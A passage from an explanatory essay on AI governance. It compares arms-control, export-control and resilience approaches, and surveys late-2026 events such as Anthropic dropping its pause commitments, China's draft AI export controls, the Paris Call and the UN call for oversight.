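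Klyman and Piliero also prefer rules on behaviour. They cite a Cold War agreement under which American and Soviet warships gave notice of dangerous manoeuvres, and suggest that states could similarly announce dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs. They would like the United States and China to pledge not to use AI to manipulate each other's public opinion beyond agreed limits. States could also accept responsibility for what their companies do, as they have in outer space. Such rules don't require anyone to separate peaceful AI from dangerous AI in advance, but they offer less protection against an accident during research, or against someone who already has the technology and ignores the rules.

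Vermeer's view lies between the two positions. He thinks a structure like the nuclear one could suit AI that poses serious risks, takes great resources to build, and depends on equipment that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, his model is genetic engineering, where scientists developed shared rules. He warns against repeating the American attempt to control encryption through export rules, which failed to stop the software from spreading.

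Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They accept that AI is transformative, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly the technology improves. A superintelligent system might find new drugs quickly, for example, but the drugs would still have to go through clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which treats AI as comparable to electricity or the internet rather than as something like a separate species.

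Kapoor and colleagues therefore want resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central to managing AI risks. Resilience would take effect where a technology is used, after it has spread. They concede that slowing change can provide valuable time, but criticise people who treat slower progress as the main way to stay safe.

Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks will be much cheaper than any defence against them, and give biological weapons as a possible case. Even where defenders can eventually win, there may be a dangerous period before they have secured everything. The nuclear record supports this warning, because no country has found an adequate defence against a large missile attack. Kurzweil's example of computer viruses is the better precedent for resilience. The disagreement is over whether AI's worst harms will be more like missiles or computer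 viruses. The answer may differ between harms, so a government could improve its defences against fraud and hacking while limiting research that might lead to a pandemic.

### What companies and governments had done by late 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. Those commitments limited research at only one company, so they were open to the replaceability argument. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the Center for AI Safety organised a statement in November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. Whatever its reasons, a company that can cancel its own pledge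 gives competitors little assurance that it will hold back if they do.

In October 2026, China proposed export controls that would limit the spread of 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese AI through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. This avoids the mistake of trying to recall software that anyone can copy, but it leaves the most widely spread models uncontrolled. Chinese officials said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

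The French presidency issued the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) on 9 November. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists the first signers as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signers say that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (text reproduced in Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

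The companies promised to provide ways to shut their systems down, to allow outside testing "where appropriate", and to share warnings of serious incidents. These measures mainly affect how AI is used, though testing before release could also delay the spread of a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak. It contains no deadlines and no common limit on risk, so a company that signed it could keep developing more powerful models without breaking it. Google and Meta did not sign the declaration.

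Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Such a framework could in principle cover research, spread and use, but governments have yet to negotiate what it would limit. The United States and China would need to take part, because Klyman and Piliero say they control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI, but neither country signed the Paris Call.
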